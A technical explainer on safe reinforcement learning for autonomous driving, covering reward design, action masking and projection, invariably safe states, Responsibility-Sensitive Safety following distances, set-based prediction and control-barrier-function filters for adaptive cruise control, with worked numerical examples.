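# Safe reinforcement learning for autonomous driving with control barrier functions and action masking

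## How a safety layer fits around a learned driving policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Applied to driving, it produces a policy, a function that turns what a vehicle observes into an action such as braking or changing lane. A policy can drive well on average and still crash, so engineers put a safety layer between it and the vehicle to check its actions and restrict or change them before they take effect. Some safety layers use control barrier functions, a tool from control theory that limits how quickly a vehicle may approach the edge of a set of safe states. Others use action masking, which lets the policy choose only from actions that have passed a safety check. Both kinds need a fallback, such as braking to a stop, for moments when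 no action passes.

### Learning to drive by trial and error

Suppose an ego vehicle, the vehicle that the policy drives, is catching up with a slower car on a two-lane road. Its state consists of its own speed, the gap, the speed of the car ahead and whatever occupies the next lane. Its actions might be to accelerate, hold speed, brake or change lane. After each action it receives a reward, which is positive for progress and strongly negative for a collision. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives distant rewards less weight. Finding out which actions lead to high rewards requires trying some whose outcomes are uncertain. This is called exploration, and at the start of training it means driving almost at random.

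In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies by self-play on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, with copies of one policy driving all the moving cars. Ten times a second, the policy receives the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, the nearest 200 pieces of road, and its own speed and route. It then picks one of seven accelerations between −4 and +4 m/s² and one of thirteen steering angles. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 points. At the strictest setting, hitting another vehicle subtracts 1 + 0.1v points, where v is the speed in m/s, and ends the drive. A crash at 20 m/s therefore subtracts 3 points, equal to the reward for twelve waypoints, and the policy also loses any points it would have earned on the rest of the drive.

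These actions come from a fixed list. In some other designs, the policy chooses a whole manoeuvre, such as following the lane or changing lanes, and a conventional planner works out the controls. In others, the policy outputs any acceleration and steering angle within the vehicle's limits. This choice affects safety because a program can check every action on a short list, but it can't check the infinitely many actions in a continuous range one by one.

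*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) describes two learning algorithms that recur in this field. A deep Q-network (DQN) needs a list of possible actions. It learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and the vehicle takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also works with continuous actions, adjusts the policy directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and keeps each adjustment small so that one bad batch of experience cannot ruin the policy.

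Learning by trial and error helps in situations that are rare in recorded driving. In a test from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations kept approaching a braking car and hit it. After self-play training, the same model slowed in time and then went around the car.

### Why a collision penalty still leaves collisions

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) shows that a crash penalty large enough to keep accidents very rare also makes it hard to learn from sampled drives. Suppose a drive ends in an accident with probability p and then scores −r, while every other drive scores between −1 and 1. Accidents lower the expected score by pr. If p is one in a million and r is 1,000, that is 0.001, which a reckless policy can offset by completing slightly more overtakes.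 Holding accidents to probability p therefore takes a penalty far above 1/p. For a target of one in a billion, r has to far exceed a billion, and the variance of the score, roughly pr², is larger still. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO estimate each improvement from sampled drives, and variance this large swamps the estimate. An accident also occurs only once in 1/p drives on average, and until one does, the samples contain no information about the penalty.

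In practice researchers have set penalties far lower than that. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether nine published reward functions scored a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway above leaving the car parked. Seven did. They also calculated, for each function, how many kilometres per collision would make driving score the same as not driving. Even the strictest function would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as they estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One defence of mild penalties is that harsh ones teach a policy that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it as the policy improves, which addresses that problem but not the rarity of accidents. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024)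 points out that a penalty for collisions alone also scores a near miss the same as a drive with plenty of room.

Training at larger scale has since made learned drivers much better. The policy in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. But policies trained by self-play alone still caused collisions in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). In one of two kinds of test traffic, their at-fault collision rate fell from 42.8% with 10 training maps to 3.2% with 10,000, but using 50,000 maps did not lower it further (3.8%). Policies can also exploit gaps in their penalties. Sisask and colleagues penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so some of their cars swung into the oncoming lane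 to get around it.

A more careful method gives collisions a separate cumulative cost and trains the policy to keep the expected cost under a limit. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that such methods still leave the probability of an unsafe state too high for driving. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, cut violations to near zero in multi-lane simulations by reducing the conflict between the safety and efficiency parts of each update. This is a real achievement, but it was measured only in simulated traffic, and a limit on average cost does not rule out any particular crash.

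Exploration is a separate danger because a policy has to act before it can learn, even with a perfect reward function, and a real crash can't be undone by a restart as it can in simulation. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) trained a policy on a real vehicle. The policy's behaviour was highly random for the first 10,000 steps, and a human had to take over frequently, but by 80,000 steps it completed the route alone. Rare hazards make exploration dangerous again later in training. In the simulated hidden-pedestrian scenario of *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), naive exploration often led to a collision, and the training method called in an expert driver whenever its risk signal rose too high. A human or expert who takes over can protect one test vehicle, but the protection depends on how well they react.

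### One control step with a safety layer

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety constraints belong outside the learner. In their design, the policy chose only "desires", such as a target speed and which cars to give way to, and a planner with no learned parts searched for a trajectory that satisfied the constraints. A safety layer also keeps the constraints outside the learner, but it lets the policy choose actions instead of desires.

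At each control step, the safety layer takes the safety-relevant part of the state from the sensors, mainly positions and speeds with their measurement error. It predicts where other road users could go. For a candidate action, it computes the states that the ego vehicle could reach and checks whether all of them are safe. Depending on the outcome, it restricts the policy's choice or changes the action that the policy proposed. The vehicle then carries out the resulting action.

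In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write the check as a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the layer has verified that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

The slower car from before makes this concrete. Let the ego vehicle travel at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a car doing 15 m/s, and let the policy decide once a second. (Real systems decide more often; a full second keeps the numbers round.) The check assumes the worst: the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² immediately, while the ego vehicle carries out its chosen acceleration a for one second and only then brakes at 8 m/s². It must come to rest with 2 m to spare. The car ahead needs 15²/16 ≈ 14.1 m to stop, which gives the ego vehicle 30 + 14.1 − 2 = 42.1 m. It will use 20 + a/2 + (20 + a)²/16. Suppose the policy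 strongly prefers to accelerate:

| Acceleration for the next second (m/s²) | Distance to standstill (m) | φ | Policy's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 51.3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0 | 45.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| −2 | 39.3 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| −4 | 34.0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| −8 | 25.0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Action masking restricts the policy's options before it chooses an action. The layer sets the probability of every unverified action to zero, then divides each remaining probability π(a|s) by the total for all verified actions, here 0.20, so that they again sum to one. The policy can no longer accelerate or hold its speed, and will most likely brake gently.

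Action projection adjusts an action after the policy has chosen it. The policy proposes +2 m/s², and the layer replaces it with the closest verified action, the â that minimises the distance between a and â subject to φ(s, â) = 1. If the ego vehicle can apply any acceleration, â is −1 m/s². The stopping distance is then exactly the available 42.1 m, which leaves the car at the limit of what the check allows. In many designs, the constraint comes from a control barrier function.

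Action replacement also acts on the policy's proposal, but discards it. When +2 fails the check, the layer substitutes a verified action chosen without regard to the proposal. This may be a fail-safe manoeuvre, here braking at 8 m/s², or a random draw from the verified actions.

Masking, replacement and projection need different things from the safety check. Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, or a large part of it, at every step. If the policy chooses among five accelerations, this takes five checks, but the set can be hard to compute when steering and acceleration are continuous. Replacement can work with a single safe action known in advance. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem in real time, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that small numerical errors can leave the problem without a solution. In their pendulum and quadrotor tests, replacement did best on average.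 The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the common arrangement of using masks for discrete actions and projection for continuous ones. Many researchers call any such safety layer a shield.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

The strength of a safety layer's guarantee is separate from how the layer intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three levels. Soft constraints, such as collision penalties and limits on expected cost, put safety into the training objective. They need no model of traffic but give no formal assurance about any single drive. A probabilistic guarantee uses a model of how likely different outcomes are to bound the chance of a violation. A hard guarantee rules out violations, both during and after training, in every situation its model covers.

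Krasowski illustrates the levels with a vehicle that must cross the path of a moving obstacle. Under soft constraints, the vehicle clips the obstacle. With a probabilistic guarantee, it stays clear within a stated confidence bound. With a hard guarantee, it slows down to let the obstacle pass in front and reaches its goal later.

The same masking mechanism can provide either of the stronger levels of safety. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every action in every state of a small grid world and masks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, an agent walking on slippery ground near lava still fell in a few times. Without a mask, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In a second world, which contained an adversary, the threshold was zero and the calculation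 assumed the adversary's worst behaviour. This requires a limit on the worst case. If a disturbance can be any size, however improbable, no action has zero risk and the strongest possible guarantee is probabilistic.

### Why a verified action at every step is enough

Checking one action at a time can keep a whole drive safe if φ(s, a) = 1 only when every possible next state is safe and has at least one verified action, as Krasowski and colleagues require. The proof is by induction. If the car starts in a safe state with a verified action, taking that action leads to another such state, whatever other road users do within the limits of the model. The same holds at each later step until the end of the drive, where the final state only needs to be safe.

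The proof does not depend on the policy. It holds even for a network with random weights at the start of training, provided that the layer checks every action, so it also covers exploration. It relies entirely on two premises.

The first premise is that the model covers everything the vehicle and its surroundings could do that is relevant to safety, and that the sensors are accurate to within the error the model assumes. The model can simplify other details, and usually does. In the example, the model assumed that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If that car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops after 11.3 m instead of 14.1 m, and an ego vehicle that had applied the projected −1 m/s² hits it at about 13 km/h. Krasowski notes that the methods in the dissertation also treat computation as instantaneous, but at 20 m/s a delay of 0.1 s uses up 2 m, the entire margin at standstill. A designer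 can make the model cover more possibilities, but the vehicle then has to drive more cautiously. If the model allowed the car ahead to stop instantly, full braking would be the only one of the five actions to pass, and the ego vehicle could not follow any car at that distance and speed.

The second premise, that a verified action always exists, can easily fail if the layer doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose it checks only that no collision can occur within the next second. Accelerating at 2 m/s² passes this check because 20 m would remain after that second even if the car ahead braked fully. But if the car ahead does brake fully, it will come to rest in another 3.1 m, which leaves the ego vehicle 23.1 m to stop. At its new speed of 22 m/s it needs 30.3 m, so a crash is certain even though every action passed the check. The layer lacks recursive feasibility, the property that a safe control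 found now ensures that one can be found at every later step.

The check used for the table has this property because it always keeps full braking available as a fallback. More generally, designers either compute beforehand a set of states that some control can always keep the vehicle within, or verify at each step a sequence of actions that ends in such a set. Moving traffic complicates both methods because a state that is safe now may not be safe a few seconds later. For projection by model predictive control, which plans a sequence of actions at every step, Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles and keep the proof valid.

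## Defining what counts as safe on the road

Before engineers can build a safety layer, they have to define the condition it will enforce. The simplest condition is that the ego vehicle isn't touching anything, but a vehicle can satisfy this even when a crash is already unavoidable. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) between crash barriers, 40 m from the stationary tail of a traffic jam, and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 30²/16 ≈ 56 m to stop, so even with full braking from this moment, it will hit the last car after 1.7 seconds, at about 58 km/h.

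A vehicle is in what roboticists call an inevitable collision state when every course of action open to it ends in a crash. A useful definition of safety has to exclude such states, so it must depend on what the vehicle can still do as well as where it is.

### Invariably safe states

Pek and Althoff's *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* defines a state as invariably safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another invariably safe state. Because the same holds for that next state, the vehicle can avoid collisions indefinitely. Let Fₜ be the set of states in which the ego vehicle overlaps no place that another road user could occupy at time t. The invariably safe set Sₜ contains the states in Fₜ from which the ego vehicle can remain collision-free at every later time. Both sets change as the traffic moves.

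Pek and Althoff start the recursion from standstill. Once the vehicle ahead has stopped, an ego vehicle standing behind it in the same lane is safe because it can stay there. (Another driver could still hit it from behind, but that would break the traffic rules.) The calculation then runs backwards in small time steps. A state is safe in one interval if the ego vehicle can get from it to the safe set of the next interval without a collision.

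They tested the definition on two plans for overtaking a slow car in town and merging behind another. Both plans last 3.5 seconds and are collision-free. One ends with the ego vehicle at 10.3 m/s, the other 2.7 m further on at 11.1 m/s. Only the slower plan ends in an invariably safe state. A rough calculation with their values, ignoring the bends in the road, shows why. The car ahead may brake at 8 m/s² at the start and stop after 7.7 m. With a reaction time of 0.3 s, the ego vehicle can stop about 1.6 m behind it after the slower plan, but after the faster plan it would need 2.4 m more room than it has.

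Computing the whole invariably safe set takes too long for a moving car, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set inside it. This set contains the states that keep a safe following distance and those from which the vehicle can swerve into a free lane in time. In the overtaking scenario, they computed the smaller set in less than 0.3 milliseconds, and its boundary fell at most 3.1 m short of the true one.

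Swerving matters most at higher speeds. In another of their scenarios, a car doing 13.5 m/s cuts in 12 m ahead of an ego vehicle doing 20 m/s. If the car then brakes fully, the ego vehicle needs nearly 20 m to avoid it by braking alone. The state is still invariably safe because the left lane is free, but the ego vehicle must start swerving within 0.15 seconds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff leave out swerving because it requires extra predictions and gained them little room on highways, so their safe set depends entirely on following distances.

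### Deriving a safe following distance

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. It does not specify a distance, so engineers have to derive one.

Let a follower at speed v_f drive a distance d behind a leader at speed v_l, measured from bumper to bumper. The leader brakes at a_l and comes to rest after v_l²/(2a_l). The follower holds its speed for a reaction time δ, covering v_f·δ, then brakes at a_f and needs another v_f²/(2a_f). It stops short of the leader if

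d > v_f·δ + v_f²/(2a_f) − v_l²/(2a_l).

If both vehicles can brake equally hard, at a, the safe distance is

d_safe = v_f·δ + (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a),

or zero if the result is negative. Subtracting d_safe from the actual gap gives a function that is positive where the gap is safe, from which engineers build barrier functions for cruise control.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, uses this formula with a reaction time of 0.32 s and braking at 11.5 m/s². For a follower at 30 m/s and a leader at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 9.6 + 500/23 ≈ 31 m. With braking at 8 m/s², it is 9.6 + 500/16 ≈ 41 m, and a reaction time of one second, typical of a human driver, raises that to 61 m.

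The choice of braking limit therefore matters a lot. A deceleration of 11.5 m/s² exceeds gravitational acceleration and requires exceptional grip. *SPOT*, Koschi and Althoff's paper on predicting traffic, uses 8 m/s² for a good, dry road. If neither vehicle can brake harder than 8 m/s², a follower that keeps only 31 m will hit the leader at about 44 km/h.

Comparing where the two vehicles would stop can also miss a collision that happens before they stop. Suppose the follower drives at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s² with no reaction delay, while the leader drives at 10 m/s and brakes at only 2 m/s², as a heavily loaded lorry might. The follower would stop after 45 m and the leader after 25 m, so a starting gap of 21 m seems to leave 1 m to spare. But the gap after t seconds is 21 − 20t + 4t², which reaches zero at t = 1.5, when the follower is still doing 15 m/s and the leader 7 m/s. Without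 the collision, the gap would be smallest when their speeds are equal, after 2.5 seconds, well before the leader stops.

Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, worked out exactly when this happens. The follower has to be faster, brake harder and come to rest sooner than the leader. The distance needed is then

(v_f − v_l)² / (2(a_f − a_l)),

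which is 25 m in the example. (A follower that can stop before reaching the leader's present position is safe in any case.) They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. For the braking limits entered, their checker accepts a gap exactly when no collision follows. They set the reaction time to zero, however, on the grounds that an automated vehicle reacts almost instantly. At 30 m/s, even 0.32 s adds 9.6 m.

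### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The equal-braking formula can also underestimate the safe distance. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the braking terms cancel and the formula gives just 9.6 m, which is enough only if the follower brakes at least as well as the leader.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, drop this assumption in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules developed at the company Mobileye. In the notation above, their safe distance is

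d_min = v_f·δ + ½·a_acc·δ² + (v_f + a_acc·δ)²/(2b_min) − v_l²/(2b_max),

again with zero in place of a negative result. Here a_acc is the follower's greatest acceleration during the reaction time, b_min the least braking it commits itself to afterwards, and b_max the hardest braking it has to expect from the leader.

The formula is more cautious in two ways. It allows for the follower speeding up when the leader starts to brake, and then braking less hard than the leader. For example, with a_acc = 3, b_min = 6 and b_max = 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.32 s, a follower at 30 m/s must stay about 65 m behind a leader at 20 m/s. The distance would be 41 m if both braked at 8 m/s² and the follower did not accelerate first. About 4 m of the increase comes from the acceleration and 20 m from the weaker braking.

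Keeping b_min below b_max also rules out the collision in the lorry example. Once the two speeds are equal, the leader slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both vehicles stand still. Comparing their stopping points is then enough to tell whether they collide.

RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap falls below d_min. The follower may accelerate by no more than a_acc during the reaction time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle that always does this never hits the one ahead, provided that the leader doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. When there are several vehicles nearby, the follower calculates the acceleration limit for each one separately and obeys the strictest. This takes little computation, and works because RSS never requires a vehicle to speed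 up for another approaching from behind.

The following distance makes precise the first of five rules:

1. Keep far enough back never to run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Never insist on a right of way that others do not yield.
4. Drive cautiously wherever someone could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent an accident whenever this is possible without creating a different one.

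Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that the RSS rules serve more to break safety down into conditions that someone can check than to prescribe how to drive. This suits a safety layer, which leaves the driving to the policy. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that the RSS rules for braking and accelerating along a lane prevent collisions.

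All these proofs depend on the values assumed for braking and reaction time. As in the earlier car-following check, if the limit on the leader's braking is too low, the proofs miss some crashes in which the leader brakes harder than assumed. Raising the limit makes the follower keep a longer gap, which reaches 90 m in the illustration if b_max is infinite. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what drivers may expect of one another.

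### Predicting what other road users could do

A following distance accounts for the vehicle ahead braking in the same lane. It doesn't cover a car that moves over from the next lane or cross traffic at an intersection. At intersections, engineers check conflict zones, the areas that two routes share. In general, a safety layer has to predict where every nearby road user could be.

A common approach is to predict the most likely motion, for instance that a car will keep its present speed and lane. This works well for choosing a route through traffic, but the safety check covers only the predicted motion. If the car brakes or turns instead, the ego vehicle may hit it while carrying out an approved plan. Assigning probabilities to several possible motions helps, but Althoff and Magdici note in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that this yields a probability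 of collision, not proof that a manoeuvre is collision-free.

Another approach considers the worst case within each lane, assuming that the vehicle ahead may brake as hard as possible at any moment but that every vehicle stays in its lane. This is sound for following another vehicle, because a leader that brakes more gently leaves more room. However, it doesn't cover lane changes, and engineers cannot add these simply by assuming the sharpest possible steering, because a gentler curve may take a car somewhere more dangerous.

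Set-based prediction covers every position that another road user could reach within assumed physical and legal limits. In a highway scene where a car from the neighbouring lane moves over, Wang and Althoff compare it with a lane-based prediction, which covers the worst case within the lane. Over 0.4 seconds, both predictions keep the ego vehicle safe. After one second, the car is outside the area covered by the lane-based prediction but still inside the area covered by the set-based one. The car keeps a safe distance from the ego vehicle, so its driver has broken no rule. A layer that planned a second ahead using the lane-based prediction could send the ego vehicle into space that the car was entitled to use.

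SPOT, the open-source tool by Koschi and Althoff, computes such a prediction in three steps for each vehicle:

1. It calculates where the vehicle could get to with any acceleration up to a limit, in any direction. After t seconds, its centre must lie within a circle of radius ½·a·t² around the point it would have reached at constant velocity. The tool then adds the vehicle's length and width, and allows for measurement errors.
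2. It calculates which stretches of road the vehicle could reach without reversing or entering a lane for oncoming traffic. Engine power limits its acceleration, and its top speed is the speed limit times a margin such as 1.2. Only places that appear in both calculations remain.
3. It removes the places in neighbouring lanes' paths where the vehicle would have to cut in too close to the ego vehicle, which traffic rules forbid. To avoid removing too much, the tool calculates this distance with a reaction time of only 0.3 s.

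The first two calculations each include every motion the real vehicle could make under the assumptions, so their overlap does too. SPOT also makes predictions for whole time intervals, which catches collisions that checks at separate instants might miss. In a test at a Munich intersection, predicting three seconds of traffic took 0.012 to 0.025 seconds per vehicle.

The method's weakness is that the areas grow quickly. At 8 m/s², the circle has a radius of 4 m after one second and 36 m after three. An ego vehicle that had to avoid the whole circle would soon have no room to drive. Koschi and Althoff therefore recommend planning the longer journey around other road users' likely motions and using set-based prediction only for the next short stretch. They also recommend keeping a fail-safe manoeuvre ready in case the following stretch fails the check.

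Researchers have tried to make the predicted areas smaller. SPOT originally treated each vehicle separately, but Koschi and Althoff later accounted for how vehicles limit one another's movements in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*. Instead of making worst-case assumptions, *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) uses a set of control inputs to spread uncertainty around an expected trajectory. Any prediction that relies on a driver's usual behavior gives less protection when the driver suddenly does something else.

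### Legal safety

Even perfect prediction could not prevent every accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a busy highway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If the surrounding cars steer into it, it cannot avoid a collision, and the only way to rule out such situations would be not to drive at all.

The usual goal is therefore legal safety, which Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) define in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* to mean that an autonomous vehicle never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. The vehicle has to cope with a vehicle ahead that brakes hard without warning or a neighbouring one that legally changes lane. It must also follow the rules itself. Under the highway rules that Wang (2022) lists in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using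 Control Barrier Functions*, it may change lane only if it will be at a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane.

The guarantee does not cover accidents caused by other drivers breaking the rules. Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 30 m/s when a car doing 20 m/s cuts in 15 m ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle reacts after 0.32 s, brakes equally hard and has no free lane, it hits the car after 1.2 s at a relative speed of 45 km/h. The required distance was 41 m, so the other driver is to blame and the ego vehicle has remained legally safe, even though its passengers have been in a serious crash.

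Removing this exclusion would make driving impractical. If SPOT allowed for illegal cut-ins, a car in the next lane could block the road ahead of the ego vehicle in almost every prediction, and few plans would pass the check. SPOT instead drops an assumption about a vehicle once that vehicle has broken it. For example, when a car enters a lane for oncoming traffic, SPOT stops assuming that the car will keep to permitted lanes. The predicted area grows, which leaves the ego vehicle less room but lets it start to react. In Wang's method, when another vehicle cuts in, the ego vehicle restores the safe distance as soon as possible. The fifth rule of RSS requires a vehicle to prevent an accident even when someone else would be to blame, if it can do so without causing another.

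Wang and Althoff's tests show how large the exclusion can be. They replaced one vehicle in each of 2,816 recorded highway scenes with an ego vehicle whose randomly proposed actions passed through a safety layer. The ego vehicle caused no collisions, but other vehicles caused collisions in 11.5% of the runs, or about one in seven of those that began in a state from which the layer could find a safe plan. This rate is a poor guide to real roads because the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react when the ego vehicle drove differently from the original. How often real drivers break the assumed rules also matters when judging a claim of safety, but these tests don't measure it.

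Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, combined set-based prediction with invariably safe states and tested the method in more than a hundred runs with a BMW 7-series, some among simulated vehicles and pedestrians. The car carried out only manoeuvres verified as legally safe, even when its planner ignored all other traffic.

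## Building a barrier-function filter for adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and slows the ego vehicle when it approaches a slower one. It is a good first application for a control barrier function because there is only one vehicle to avoid and one control to restrict, the ego vehicle's acceleration. The safety layer, often called a filter, uses action projection to replace an unsafe acceleration with the closest safe one.

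### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

The designer starts with a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For cruise control, h might be the actual gap minus the safe following distance. A positive value shows that there is margin left, but not how quickly the ego vehicle is using it up. The barrier condition therefore limits how fast h may fall:

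dh/dt ≥ −γh.

γ is a positive constant with units of 1/s. If γ = 1, h may fall at up to 20 m/s when it is 20 m, at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m, and not at all when it is zero.

A vehicle that starts in the safe set and always obeys this condition never leaves it, so the set is forward invariant. The condition lets h fall no faster than dh/dt = −γh, whose solution is h(0)e^(−γt). Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), and this lower bound is never negative when h(0) ≥ 0.

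Whether the vehicle can obey the condition depends on its controls. Engineers usually write the motion as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, u the control, f(x) the motion with no control applied and g(x) the effect of the control. By the chain rule, the condition becomes

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x),

where the gradient ∇h(x) contains the rate at which h changes with each part of the state. The function h is a control barrier function if at least one allowed u satisfies this inequality at every state in the safe set. (The general definition replaces γh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.)

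Whether a function qualifies as a barrier function depends on which controls are allowed. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Singletary and colleagues, 2019) lets the control u be any real number, while *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) restricts it to a set that the designer can choose to match the vehicle. A function can qualify under the looser definition by relying on braking at 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can deliver. A function is therefore only a candidate barrier function until someone has checked it against the vehicle's real limits.

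### Changing the policy's action as little as possible

Many controls usually satisfy the condition, and the filter has to pick one. If the policy proposes u_π, the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − u_π‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γh(x) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The barrier constraint is linear in u even when h is a complicated function of the state, because the current state is known and u is the only unknown. Computers solve such problems quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues cite quadratic programs that ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and scale-model cars.

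In cruise control, the constraint reduces to an upper limit on acceleration, so the filter outputs the lower of the policy's proposed acceleration and that limit. If the policy already brakes hard enough, the filter leaves its action unchanged.

The constraint contains f and g, so the guarantee depends on how accurately they model the vehicle. Taylor and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated Segway by changing its mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% without correcting the filter's model. The filter could no longer keep the Segway within its tilt limits.

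### The first cruise controllers with barrier functions

Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced the combination of barrier functions and quadratic programs in their 2014 paper, *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*. Their program computed the wheel force directly, rather than correcting a learned policy, to reach a set speed while keeping a safe distance. When the two goals conflicted, it could relax the speed goal but not the barrier constraint.

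For the distance, they used a drivers' rule of thumb: keep back at least half as many metres as the speedometer shows in km/h. With speed in m/s, this is a time headway of 1.8 seconds, which gives

h = d − 1.8v,

where d is the gap and v the ego vehicle's speed.

Earlier barrier methods did not let the system move any closer to the edge of the safe set, which is equivalent to setting γ to zero. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada let it approach the edge, but more and more slowly as it got closer. They wrote the rule in terms of B = −ln(h/(1 + h)), which grows to infinity at the edge, and required dB/dt ≤ γ/B. The 2016 paper added the form used here, which uses h directly. This form avoids the huge values that B takes near the edge, which are awkward for a car's onboard computer, and it gave smoother accelerations in simulation.

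In the 2014 simulation, the ego vehicle started at 20 m/s with a set speed of 24 m/s, 100 m behind a car travelling at a constant 13.9 m/s. It sped up, then slowed to the lead car's speed without breaking the headway rule. But it exceeded the comfort limit of 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) during both acceleration and braking.

The headway barrier h = d − 1.8v can require more braking than a car can deliver. Ignoring air resistance, h changes at the rate v_lead − v − 1.8u, which must not be negative at the edge of the safe set. At that edge, a car doing 24 m/s behind one doing 13.9 m/s must therefore brake at 10.1/1.8 ≈ 5.6 m/s² or more. A car limited to 2.9 m/s² cannot brake that hard, so h is only a candidate barrier for it, though h would be valid if braking were unlimited.

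Ames and colleagues repaired it by also subtracting the distance that the ego vehicle loses while slowing to the leader's speed at the limit c:

h = d − 1.8v − (v − v_lead)²/(2c).

At 24 m/s, the required gap grows from 43 m to about 61 m. In the second simulation, the ego vehicle started braking sooner and stayed within the limit throughout. This barrier assumes the leader's speed is constant, but in 2016 Ames and colleagues extended the method to leaders that speed up and brake.

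### Deriving a filter from stopping distances

For a learned policy in real traffic, the filter has to allow for a leader that brakes as hard as it can. Suppose that both vehicles can brake at b and that the ego vehicle reacts instantly. Let

h = d + v_lead²/(2b) − v²/(2b).

The barrier function is the actual gap minus the safe following distance. It equals the space that would be left between the two vehicles if both immediately braked fully to a stop.

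To find the barrier condition, the designer works out how quickly each term changes:

1. The gap d changes at the rate v_lead − v.
2. The leader's stopping distance v_lead²/(2b) changes at v_lead·a_lead/b, where a_lead is the leader's acceleration. In the worst case a_lead = −b, and the rate is −v_lead.
3. The last term, −v²/(2b), changes at −vu/b, where u is the ego vehicle's acceleration.

The leader's speed cancels in the sum, which leaves dh/dt = −v(1 + u/b). Requiring this to be at least −γh and solving for u gives the filter:

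u ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

If h ≥ 0, the right-hand side is at least −b, so full braking always satisfies the condition. That makes h a valid control barrier function for this vehicle, and the quadratic program has a solution whenever the state is in the safe set.

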